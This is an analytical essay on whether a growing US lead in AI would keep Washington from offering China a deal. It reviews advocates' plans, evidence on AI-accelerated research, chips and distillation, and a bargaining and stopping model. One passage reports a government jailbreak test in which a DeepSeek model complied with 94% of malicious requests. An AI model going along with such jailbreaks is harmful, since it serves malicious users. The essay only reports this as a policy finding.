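# Why a Growing AI Lead May Keep the Leading State from Ever Offering Its Rival a Deal

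## The plan to win first and offer terms later

Several American writers on artificial intelligence argue that the United States should first get far ahead of China in AI and then offer it an agreement on how both countries will use and limit the technology. Supporters think a large lead would make a safe and lasting agreement possible. The proposal is part of a wider debate about how the balance of power would change if one state built superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best human minds, before the others did.

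Some writers who propose winning first and offering terms later also expect a lead in AI to grow, because a country with better AI can use it to build still better AI. Each year, a government that believes this will expect to bargain from a stronger position the next year, so it may keep putting off the offer without ever deciding against it.

The *leader* is the state ahead in AI, and the *rival* is the state behind it. In most of the literature these are the United States and China, though the logic would hold for any pair. In a *deal*, the leader gives up some use of its advantage by sharing benefits, accepting limits or promising not to interfere, and the rival restrains itself in return.

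In bargaining theory, a side's *outside option* is what it can expect to get without a deal. A house seller, for example, can more easily turn down a low bid if a second buyer is waiting. In an AI race, the rival's outside option might be to keep racing, to steal the leader's work or to sabotage it, while the leader's might be to carry on alone and win outright. Each side has reason to sign only if the deal leaves it better off than its outside option. The *surplus* is the value a deal creates beyond the two outside options, and it is all the two sides have to bargain over.

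The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for technological and other advantages great enough to permit complete world domination. A state can lead in AI for years without having such an advantage.

### The plan in its advocates' own texts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the bluntest version of this plan in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that AI able to do the work of AI researchers might arrive around 2027 and lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which automated researchers improve AI much faster than people could. His example of what a technological lead can do in war is the Gulf War of 1991, when the US-led coalition, with weapons some twenty to thirty years ahead of Iraq's, destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence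 could be just as decisive, because the AI would do decades of military research in a few years. He thinks the leader could probably even destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

The offer comes once an American victory is no longer in doubt: "that's when we offer a deal to China and other adversaries." The United States would guarantee non-interference in their affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, those states would accept non-proliferation and safety norms. Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because its leaders will know they cannot win. The United States would still have a reason to make the offer, he argues, because it would rather avoid a feverish standoff or a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western projects.

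Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a related strategy in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). The physicist Max Tegmark quotes and attacks the passage in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). In Amodei's version, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is an offer to share the benefits of AI with more and more countries if they support the coalition's strategy for promoting democracy. As the group grows, the adversaries would become more isolated, until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world" and give up competing. Amodei likens this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology.

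Aschenbrenner would have the United States withhold its offer until it has all but won, whereas Amodei would have the coalition offer its bargain early, first to friends, and let the adversary decide when to join. The coalition could not then put off the offer in the same way, although it could still demand more in return as it grew stronger. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei puts more weight on containment, writing that a coalition of democracies with predominance in AI could defend itself against autocracies and also "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses."

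Anthropic set out a position as a company in *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May. It sketches two futures. In one, the United States tightens its export controls on chips and puts a stop to "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories harvest the outputs of American models in order to train their own. By 2028 American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is still growing. In the other future Washington does neither, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. At the time of writing Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. (Anthropic competes with the laboratories whose access to chips it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial interest in the answer.)

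Anthropic calls a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for democratic states to get favourable terms from authoritarian ones, and says engagement with China has the best prospects when the United States holds a large advantage in capabilities. It does not describe a single offer. In its first scenario, the lead gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. But Anthropic supports dialogue on AI safety with Chinese experts now, "when possible", arguing that both countries share some of the risks. It also expects an ongoing contest for advantage rather than a race with a finish line. That is probably more realistic, but it leaves out the moment of clear victory, the one event Aschenbrenner relied on to bring about the offer.

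### Why they want the lead first

Much of the case concerns safety. Aschenbrenner expects new technical problems in controlling AI systems to arise in the period around superintelligence. He thinks the leading country may need to slow down during that period, perhaps by six months, or move a large share of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country two years ahead could, in his phrase, "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but one only two months ahead would keep racing for fear that its rival would get there first.

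Anthropic makes the same point about companies and regulators. If Chinese models are close behind, it argues, American firms will feel pressure to release new models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test that used a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. These figures are a reason to worry about who builds the most powerful systems, but they are weaker evidence on whether a wider gap would make Chinese laboratories any more careful. A laboratory that has fallen far behind might well take less care in order to catch up.

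The advocates also fear what an authoritarian government would do with the lead. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders or change sides. Aschenbrenner argues that robotic forces programmed for perfect obedience would remove that check, along with the threat of coups and revolts, and could make a dictatorship permanent. Amodei shares this fear and extends it to relations between states, where a country with no comparable AI would find itself "outsmarted at every turn". On this view, a deal between equals is much worse than winning, even if both sides keep it, because the authoritarian side would still have powerful AI to use at home. Amodei makes this point when he warns of a world split into autocratic spheres.

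The alternative is to agree a treaty now, while the two sides are fairly close. Aschenbrenner calls this fanciful. He argues that any government that takes AI seriously enough to fear an accident will also see that falling a few months behind could mean falling behind for good. Each side would be tempted to break out of the treaty with a secret crash programme and would suspect the other of having started one. He contrasts this with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Cheating by building more would have gained either side little, because the other could still retaliate. When arsenals are very small or the technology is moving fast, a small violation can overturn the balance. He cites the naval limits agreed after the First World War as a case where disarmament reduced stability. Amodei is also "a skeptic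 about most kinds of international cooperation on AI", with a possible exception for biological weapons, which even dictatorships have reason to fear.

The breakout argument is serious, but it depends heavily on a crash programme staying secret. If each side could detect such a programme early, a cheater would gain much less, and a treaty between near-equals would look less fragile than Aschenbrenner supposes.

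He also appeals to precedent. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation regime, which he calls "the only path that's been shown to work". It largely worked with countries that had no bomb. But the offer wasn't made to the Soviet Union, which already had its own arsenal and helped sponsor the non-proliferation treaty. The precedent therefore shows two leading states offering weaker ones help in return for restraint, and is little evidence about an offer to the main rival.

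### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The two governments do talk about AI, but on narrower matters than the plan covers. When Donald Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House in September 2026, they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The name is misleading, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, and the Chinese government's announcement uses just "AI" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two sides also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) nonetheless describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the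 dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the meeting was warm but left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

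Of these steps, only the understanding on military decisions concerns what either country may do with its AI, and it applies equally to both. The United States does not trade part of its lead for Chinese restraint in any of them. Trump explained in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. If he thinks the lead is worth more than the limits he could get for it today, his reasoning is much like the leader's in the objection below, although he has not said that he plans to make a larger offer later.

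### The objection

Tegmark criticizes the plan on different grounds. He argues that if the United States races to build AI as capable as people, China almost certainly will too, and that both will cut corners and build it before anyone knows how to control it. He calls this a suicide race because both countries lose if either builds AI that it can't control. He wants each country instead to adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, move at full speed on AI tools it can control, and hold back other AI until developers can show that it is safe.

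The objection from postponement needs none of that. One can grant that the United States stays ahead, that it keeps control of its AI, and that its leaders sincerely mean to make the offer. The trouble comes from four premises:

1. **The lead compounds.** Having the lead speeds up the leader's further progress, so with each year that passes the leader is further ahead.
2. **Better terms follow greater strength.** The further ahead the leader is, the worse the rival's outside option becomes, and the more the rival will concede in a deal.
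3. **Delay costs the leader less than it gains.** The cost of delay is everything the leader loses or risks by putting off a deal for a year, including catastrophe, attack and the loss of its lead. In every year, this cost is smaller than the improvement in terms.
4. **Nothing fixes the date of the offer.** No promise, law or outside event obliges the leader to make the offer at a particular time, so it decides afresh each year.

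*Conclusion:* no date arrives at which offering beats waiting.

As an invented example, suppose a deal would be worth 60 to the leader this year, 70 next year and 80 the year after, and that the leader loses 4 for each year it waits. Offering now brings 60 and waiting a year brings 66, so the leader waits. A year later it compares 70 with 76 and waits again. If it lost 12 for each year of waiting, it would do better to offer at once, even though its terms were still improving at the same rate. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore not enough to show that the leader should wait. Premise 3 must also hold every year, because the leader should make the offer in any year when it would lose more than it gained by waiting.

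The leader in the example can sincerely intend, each year, to make the offer the following year. Even so, waiting may not benefit it. The terms of a deal matter only if the leader eventually makes one, and a series of postponements, each sensible at the time, could end in disaster or in no agreement at all.

The plan's own advocates supply several of the argument's premises. Amodei and Anthropic both support premise 1. Amodei warns of a "runaway advantage", since each generation of AI can help to design the next and the current leader may therefore pull further ahead. Anthropic writes that an advantage in computing power "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead, and it describes a "self-reinforcing cycle" in which the lead attracts allies and the allies strengthen the lead. Premise 2 is close to Anthropic's statement that engagement goes best from a large advantage.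 On premise 4, Aschenbrenner ties the offer to the point at which a decisive win becomes clear, and he leaves the leading state, which gains by waiting, to judge when that has happened. The advocates do not state premise 3. Aschenbrenner's insistence that every month of lead matters favours it, but his fear of last-ditch sabotage counts against it.

All four premises are open to dispute. The first may fail because a lead can shrink through theft, copying and trade, and both Aschenbrenner and Anthropic complain that this is happening to the American one. The second assumes that bargaining strength comes from AI alone. In May 2026, when American models were ahead, Chatham House's *Trump's treatment of US allies has weakened his negotiating position with Xi* (2026) argued that Washington was negotiating in Beijing from a weaker position because it had alienated the partners who used to amplify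 its influence. A rival may also doubt that a much stronger state would keep its word, in which case extra strength would lead to worse terms. The third premise is the most vulnerable, because AI itself could go badly wrong or the rival could attack before it falls hopelessly behind. The fourth is true of the plan as Aschenbrenner wrote it, but a government could change that by naming a date, if the rival had some reason to believe it.

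## How an AI lead could feed on itself, and what holds it back

Premise 1 is that a lead in AI compounds. Whether that is true depends partly on what "further ahead" means, and writers on the American lead over China use the phrase in at least three ways.

The usual measure of an AI lead is time. If a Chinese model that comes out in August matches an American one from January, China is seven months behind. The lead can also be expressed as a ratio of what the two sides' AI can do, such as how much research each side's systems get through in a day. A third measure is bargaining leverage, meaning how much more the rival would concede because of the lead. Leverage is what matters for a deal, and it is the hardest of the three to observe. It depends on whether the leader has turned its AI into weapons, wealth or alliances, and on what the rival can still threaten or withhold without good AI.

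A lead can stay the same in months while the ratio between the two sides' capabilities grows. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in capability every year and the rival follows the same path seven months behind. The leader's AI then stays about 1.5 times as capable as the rival's. If both sides speed up until capability doubles every six months, and the rival is still seven months behind, the ratio rises to about 2.2. To hold it at 1.5, the rival would have to cut its lag to three and a half months.

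So premise 1 could be true even if China never falls another month behind, provided progress keeps speeding up. If progress slowed, the same lag would matter less and less. Three feedback loops could cause this acceleration, and they differ in how fast they would work and how easily a rival could share in them.

### AI that does AI research

The most discussed loop is the one Amodei has in mind, in which each generation of AI helps build the next. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson work out when this would make progress accelerate. They assume that AI can do every task in AI research and that the number of chips is fixed, so all further progress has to come from better software. Better software lets the same chips run more automated researchers. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each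 further improvement takes more work than the last.

Their toy example measures work in papers. One automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months, and the third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce doubles each time. If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on. Efficiency would mathematically become infinite after eight months, though real software would reach physical limits first.

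The general condition depends on *r*, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. To double the software once more, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). The workforce has meanwhile doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings get faster if *r* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1, and growth stays exponential if *r* is exactly 1. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, and at *r* = 3 it takes 63% as long.

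The same number determines whether a lead grows or shrinks. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path two months behind. On the accelerating path in the toy example, the leader's software is twice as efficient as the rival's in month two and 16 times as efficient in month seven, though the lag is still two months. On the slowing path, the leader's software is never more than twice as efficient, and the two are level for a growing share of the time.

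Estimates of *r* tend to be above 1, but they vary a lot. The research group Epoch AI compared how fast algorithms had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Eth and Davidson report that its median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for some other algorithms were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for solving logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. All of these estimates describe research by humans, who had more chips to work with every year.

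The main objection rests on that last point. AI researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes about two thirds of research output to computing power, in the way economists divide output between machines and labour. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips would then raise research output by only 26%. This cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1, so *r* as measured above would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate. Of Epoch's estimates, only the one for satisfiability programs does. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs cheaper, so a fixed stock of chips supports more and more of them. The post proposes tests, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets.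 Until someone runs them, theory alone can't settle whether the loop would keep accelerating.

By late 2026 there was some evidence from inside a leading laboratory, Anthropic, where staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) points out that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding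 up further. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR took no payment, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial interest both in looking fast and in keeping its methods from competitors.

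Other evidence points to a smaller effect. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output, because Anthropic staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Colleagues at METR disagreed. Earlier in the year, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, though probably not enough to speed up progress by a large factor. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed them to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a technique can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop, and other laboratories can adopt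 it.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). Things may have changed within weeks, or the two statements may rest on different measures. Google, too, sells AI, and it has reasons both to reassure the public and to impress customers.

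Even the higher figures compare a company with its own past. A national lead can compound through this loop only if American laboratories gain more from AI assistance than Chinese ones do. American laboratories have the better models, but the difference in gains may be modest, because anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

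### Computing power that buys better algorithms

In a second loop, a laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. Its better models earn more money, which it spends on more chips. Anthropic relies on part of this loop when it writes that an advantage in computing power compounds into an algorithmic one. Training AI agents strengthens the loop, because an agent learns by attempting tasks repeatedly in simulated or real software environments, and each attempt uses computing time.

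The United States is far ahead on this count. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has ended up there and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI sites, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, according to Epoch's November 2026 study of Horinger.

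Horinger is nevertheless growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which relies largely on satellite images, puts the site's capacity at the equivalent of 19,000 Nvidia H100 chips in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, and projects 141,000 by early 2028. But American capacity is growing too, and from a much higher base. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

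If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, a software explosion becomes less likely, because automated researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. But the same bottleneck favours whoever has the most chips, so a sceptic about runaway AI may still have good reason to expect the American lead to last.

But the United States has usually been months ahead of China rather than years, although it has received about seven times as much computing power since 2022. Chips evidently don't turn into capability at a constant rate. Chinese developers have made their models cheaper to train and run, and they have learned much from American work. They have also obtained American chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about eight times Horinger's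 present capacity and roughly a third of all China's computing power. Trade records suggest that some of the chips came through Malaysia. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The leader's own trade policy can shrink the gap much faster than smugglers can. The United States could sell China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in one year. That would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, which opposes loosening export controls. So the chip loop compounds an American lead only while Washington keeps and enforces the controls.

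### Output turned into machine labour

The slowest of the three loops involves the whole economy. Today a country can use its output to create more workers only by raising children. If AI and robots could do all the work that people do, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output to invest in building still more. Davidson explores this in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. Under exponential growth, two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. If growth speeds up as output rises, the larger country grows faster and its lead widens.

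Davidson illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's output at the start, t is the time in years, and k sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The equation amounts to assuming that a country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. Take a leader with a starting output of 1 and a rival with 0.8, and let k be 0.05 a year. The leader begins by growing at 5% a year and the rival at 4%.

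| Year | Leader's output | Rival's output | Ratio | Rival's lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 15 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 18 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 19 | 20 | 3.33 | 6 | 5 |

Under equal exponential growth, the ratio of the leader's output to the rival's would have stayed at 1.25. Here it climbs to 6 by year 19, even though the rival is still only five years behind. For example, the rival reaches an output of 2 in year 15, five years after the leader did.

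The loop in this example also starts slowly. After one year the ratio has risen only from 1.25 to 1.26, and most of the gain comes in the last few years. A government that waited a year early on would gain almost nothing from the loop. The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year 20, so by then it no longer describes a real economy.

It is unclear how much of this could happen. Large economies have been doubling about every thirty years. Davidson says they would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly all of the world's output. He thinks very advanced technology could allow economies to double within weeks, but acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

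The lead might also be temporary. Once the leader had discovered most of the technology that is possible, its growth would slow and others would catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, above all in space. Far more energy is available there than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. A country that used a temporary lead to take most of the solar system could keep its share even after others had matched its technology.

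### Trade, supply chains and copying

Davidson's first objection to the growth model is that it treats each country as a closed economy, when in fact countries trade. If bigger economies grow faster, so do bigger trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI, much as Britain's share of the world economy multiplied during the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

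On the second route, an American lead compounds only if the allies stay in the bloc, but they may have doubts about joining. If the bloc deliberately outgrew everyone else, its members would see that a majority of them could later do the same to the minority. Davidson answers that a shared ideology, or commitments that AI makes easier to enforce, might hold the bloc together.

His next objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on a long chain of suppliers in many countries, including the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines print the circuits. A country that cut itself off would have to rediscover much of what others already know. Davidson gives this objection little weight. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half. It could also withdraw gradually,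 or threaten to withdraw to get trade terms that preserved its advantage.

The objection he finds most convincing is diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to others. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leader had to make from scratch. This is why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. Similarly, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. Even OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph showing that performance rose as the model used more computing power on a question, made such systems much easier to reproduce.

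Copying would be hard to stop because the leader's own companies profit from it. American AI is most valuable when combined with factories, machines and workers, and most of those are in other countries. Davidson imagines an American AI system teaching workers in Germany how to build new robots in existing factories. The American firm earns a fee, but the robots and the capacity to build more are in Germany. Banning such sales would make the United States poorer in the short run, and the customers might turn to Chinese firms.

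He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, whether the United States or China, could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls until it outgrows the authoritarian states.

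### Whether copying can keep pace

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who writes forecasts of AI development, thinks Davidson overrates diffusion because it depends on people leaking, spying, taking products apart and retooling factories at human speed. If AI sped up the leader's research 100-fold, the leader would do the equivalent of fifty years of work in the six months a rival might need to copy a new product. Kokotajlo also expects leaks to dwindle. Once AI systems do the research inside a data centre, few people, if any, will know the important secrets, and a foreign government won't be able to plant a human spy among the researchers.

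Davidson replied that copying should speed up along with invention, because the copier would have AI too and would start with a product to study. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be true of a rival with equally good AI. But he argued that a rival six months behind would have much weaker systems at that stage, so it would reverse-engineer products faster than people can but more slowly than the leader invents them. Davidson agreed that six months would then be a very large advantage. They still disagreed about how far a software explosion would go, how soon factories and robots would multiply after it, and whether firms like ASML could hold out for a large share of the gains.

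Kokotajlo's argument is strong if AI speeds up research 100 times, but the highest measured estimates for 2026 are close to 2 or 3 times. If research runs twice as fast, a rival that needs seven months to copy the leader falls behind by fourteen months of progress at the old pace, which is a real but survivable loss. Diffusion strongly limits the lead today, but this effect would weaken as AI sped up AI research more, and it might fail just when the lead began to matter most.

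Copying also depends less on human speed than it used to. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which it can collect automatically. In February 2026 Anthropic said that teams linked to the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and in September it reported a larger campaign. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026), recounts these disclosures but cautions that they are Anthropic's own findings, which the Chinese companies have not fully confirmed. Here too Anthropic has a commercial interest. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models.

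Qi points out that distillation let Chinese laboratories learn from American models, so each American advance also improved the training data available to them. American firms are now trying to block distillation while increasingly using their own models to develop the next ones. Qi argues that if both trends continue, a fairly stable gap in time could become a lasting difference in the speed of research, though he doesn't think the evidence shows that this has happened yet.

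American firms can only partly prevent distillation of their best models while they sell access to them. A laboratory could prevent it by keeping a model for internal use, but it would then lose the revenue that pays for chips. Selling access therefore helps the chip loop but weakens the research loop.

### The gap between American and Chinese models

If the lead were compounding strongly, comparisons of the two countries' models over time should show some widening of the gap. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. Across these figures, the lag varies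 without a clear trend.

During the summer of 2026, China seemed to be catching up. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat two leading American models in tests of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the race reset. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence had put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% by October, though the Chinese state owns China Daily and has an interest in the gap looking small.

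Then the gap seemed to widen again. In early December, Qi described a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and came twelfth. Much of the change came from Artificial Analysis revising its test in late October to add harder reasoning problems, real software engineering and more questions that developers can't see in advance. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world on the older version.

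Qi thinks the new test comes closer to what matters, and independent evidence supports that view. According to CAISI, Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. CAISI's estimate for Kimi rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, but The Decoder notes that Chinese models have consistently trailed the American trend on these skills since early 2025. Percentage gaps are a poor guide in any case, because models' scores bunch together as they approach full marks on a test, even if the models differ greatly on harder work.

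Epoch AI's index allows a rough check on whether the same gap in capability now corresponds to less time. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 points and China's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gap equalled nearly eight months of progress. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, but by only four months. Almost the same gap now takes about half the time to cover, as one would expect if the frontier had begun to move faster. The comparison is loose, because the first gap is between two countries and the second is between open and closed models. Still, it suggests that the lag in months could be shrinking even though the lead in capability has hardly shrunk.

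These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. The research loop uses a laboratory's internal models, including unreleased ones, so if American firms hold back stronger models than Chinese firms do, the gap between public models understates the real gap.

The evidence so far only partly supports premise 1. American laboratories seem to be using AI to speed up their own research, perhaps doubling its pace in the best-studied case, and the United States has a large advantage in chips that Huawei is unlikely to close by 2028. But the lag in months hasn't grown steadily since 2023. If American progress is twice as fast as before, a constant seven-month lag now covers about fourteen months of progress at the old pace. In that sense the lead may have grown, though by much less than talk of a runaway advantage implies.

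Whether the lead keeps growing depends largely on what the leader does. Chip sales, smuggling and distillation all slow the compounding, and Washington could restrict each of them, though doing so would take money, enforcement effort or goodwill. In a runaway software explosion, the lead would depend little on these choices, because rivals could no longer copy fast enough to slow its growth much. Short of that, a government that delays its offer because the lead is growing is also counting on its successors to maintain the restrictions despite these burdens.

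## The leader's choice between offering now and waiting

Even with a growing lead, the leader gains by waiting only if the deal improves by more than the leader loses from the delay. That condition holds if premises 2 and 3 are both true. Economists call this an optimal stopping problem. Their usual rule works well when growth slows over time, but it can give the wrong answer when the leader's advantage compounds.

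### The stopping rule

The classic case is a forester deciding when to fell a growing tree. Suppose a young tree will gain 8% in value this year, while the money from selling its timber would earn 3% in a bank. The forester should wait. Older trees grow more slowly, and the forester should fell this one once its value is growing by only 3% a year.

The leader can treat a deal in the same way. Let V(t) be what a deal signed in year t would be worth to the leader at that time, and let *d* be the cost of delay, as a percentage of the deal's value per year. Part of *d* is ordinary impatience, since people value a benefit less if it comes later. The rest comes from the harm and risk that the leader bears while it has no deal. The rule is to keep waiting while

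V′(t) / V(t) > d

where the left-hand side is the yearly growth rate of the deal's value.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make the same comparison for two firms developing a dangerous technology, and note that their model may also fit states such as the United States and China. Advancing the technology raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. If its rival has stopped, a firm should continue as long as the yearly percentage growth in its profits exceeds the yearly risk of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the advantage of continuing shrinks as the technology advances, so there is a single best stopping point. That assumption fits a tree but may not fit a lead that grows faster and faster.

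### An example with an accelerating lead

Take the two economies from the growth equation in the previous section. Purely as an illustration, suppose that a deal divides a prize of fixed size, and that the leader's share of the prize equals its share of the two countries' combined output. The leader's output in year t is 1/(1 − 0.05t) and the rival's is 0.8/(1 − 0.04t), so the leader's share works out as

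(1 − 0.04t) / (1.8 − 0.08t)

Suppose also that the leader discounts the future at 2% a year and that delay costs it nothing else.

| Year of the deal | Leader's share | Yearly growth of the share | Value to the leader today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.4% | 0.556 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 1.3% | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.667 | 3.3% | 0.49 |
| 19 | 0.857 | 12% | 0.59 |
| 20 | nears 1 | nears 20% | 0.67 |

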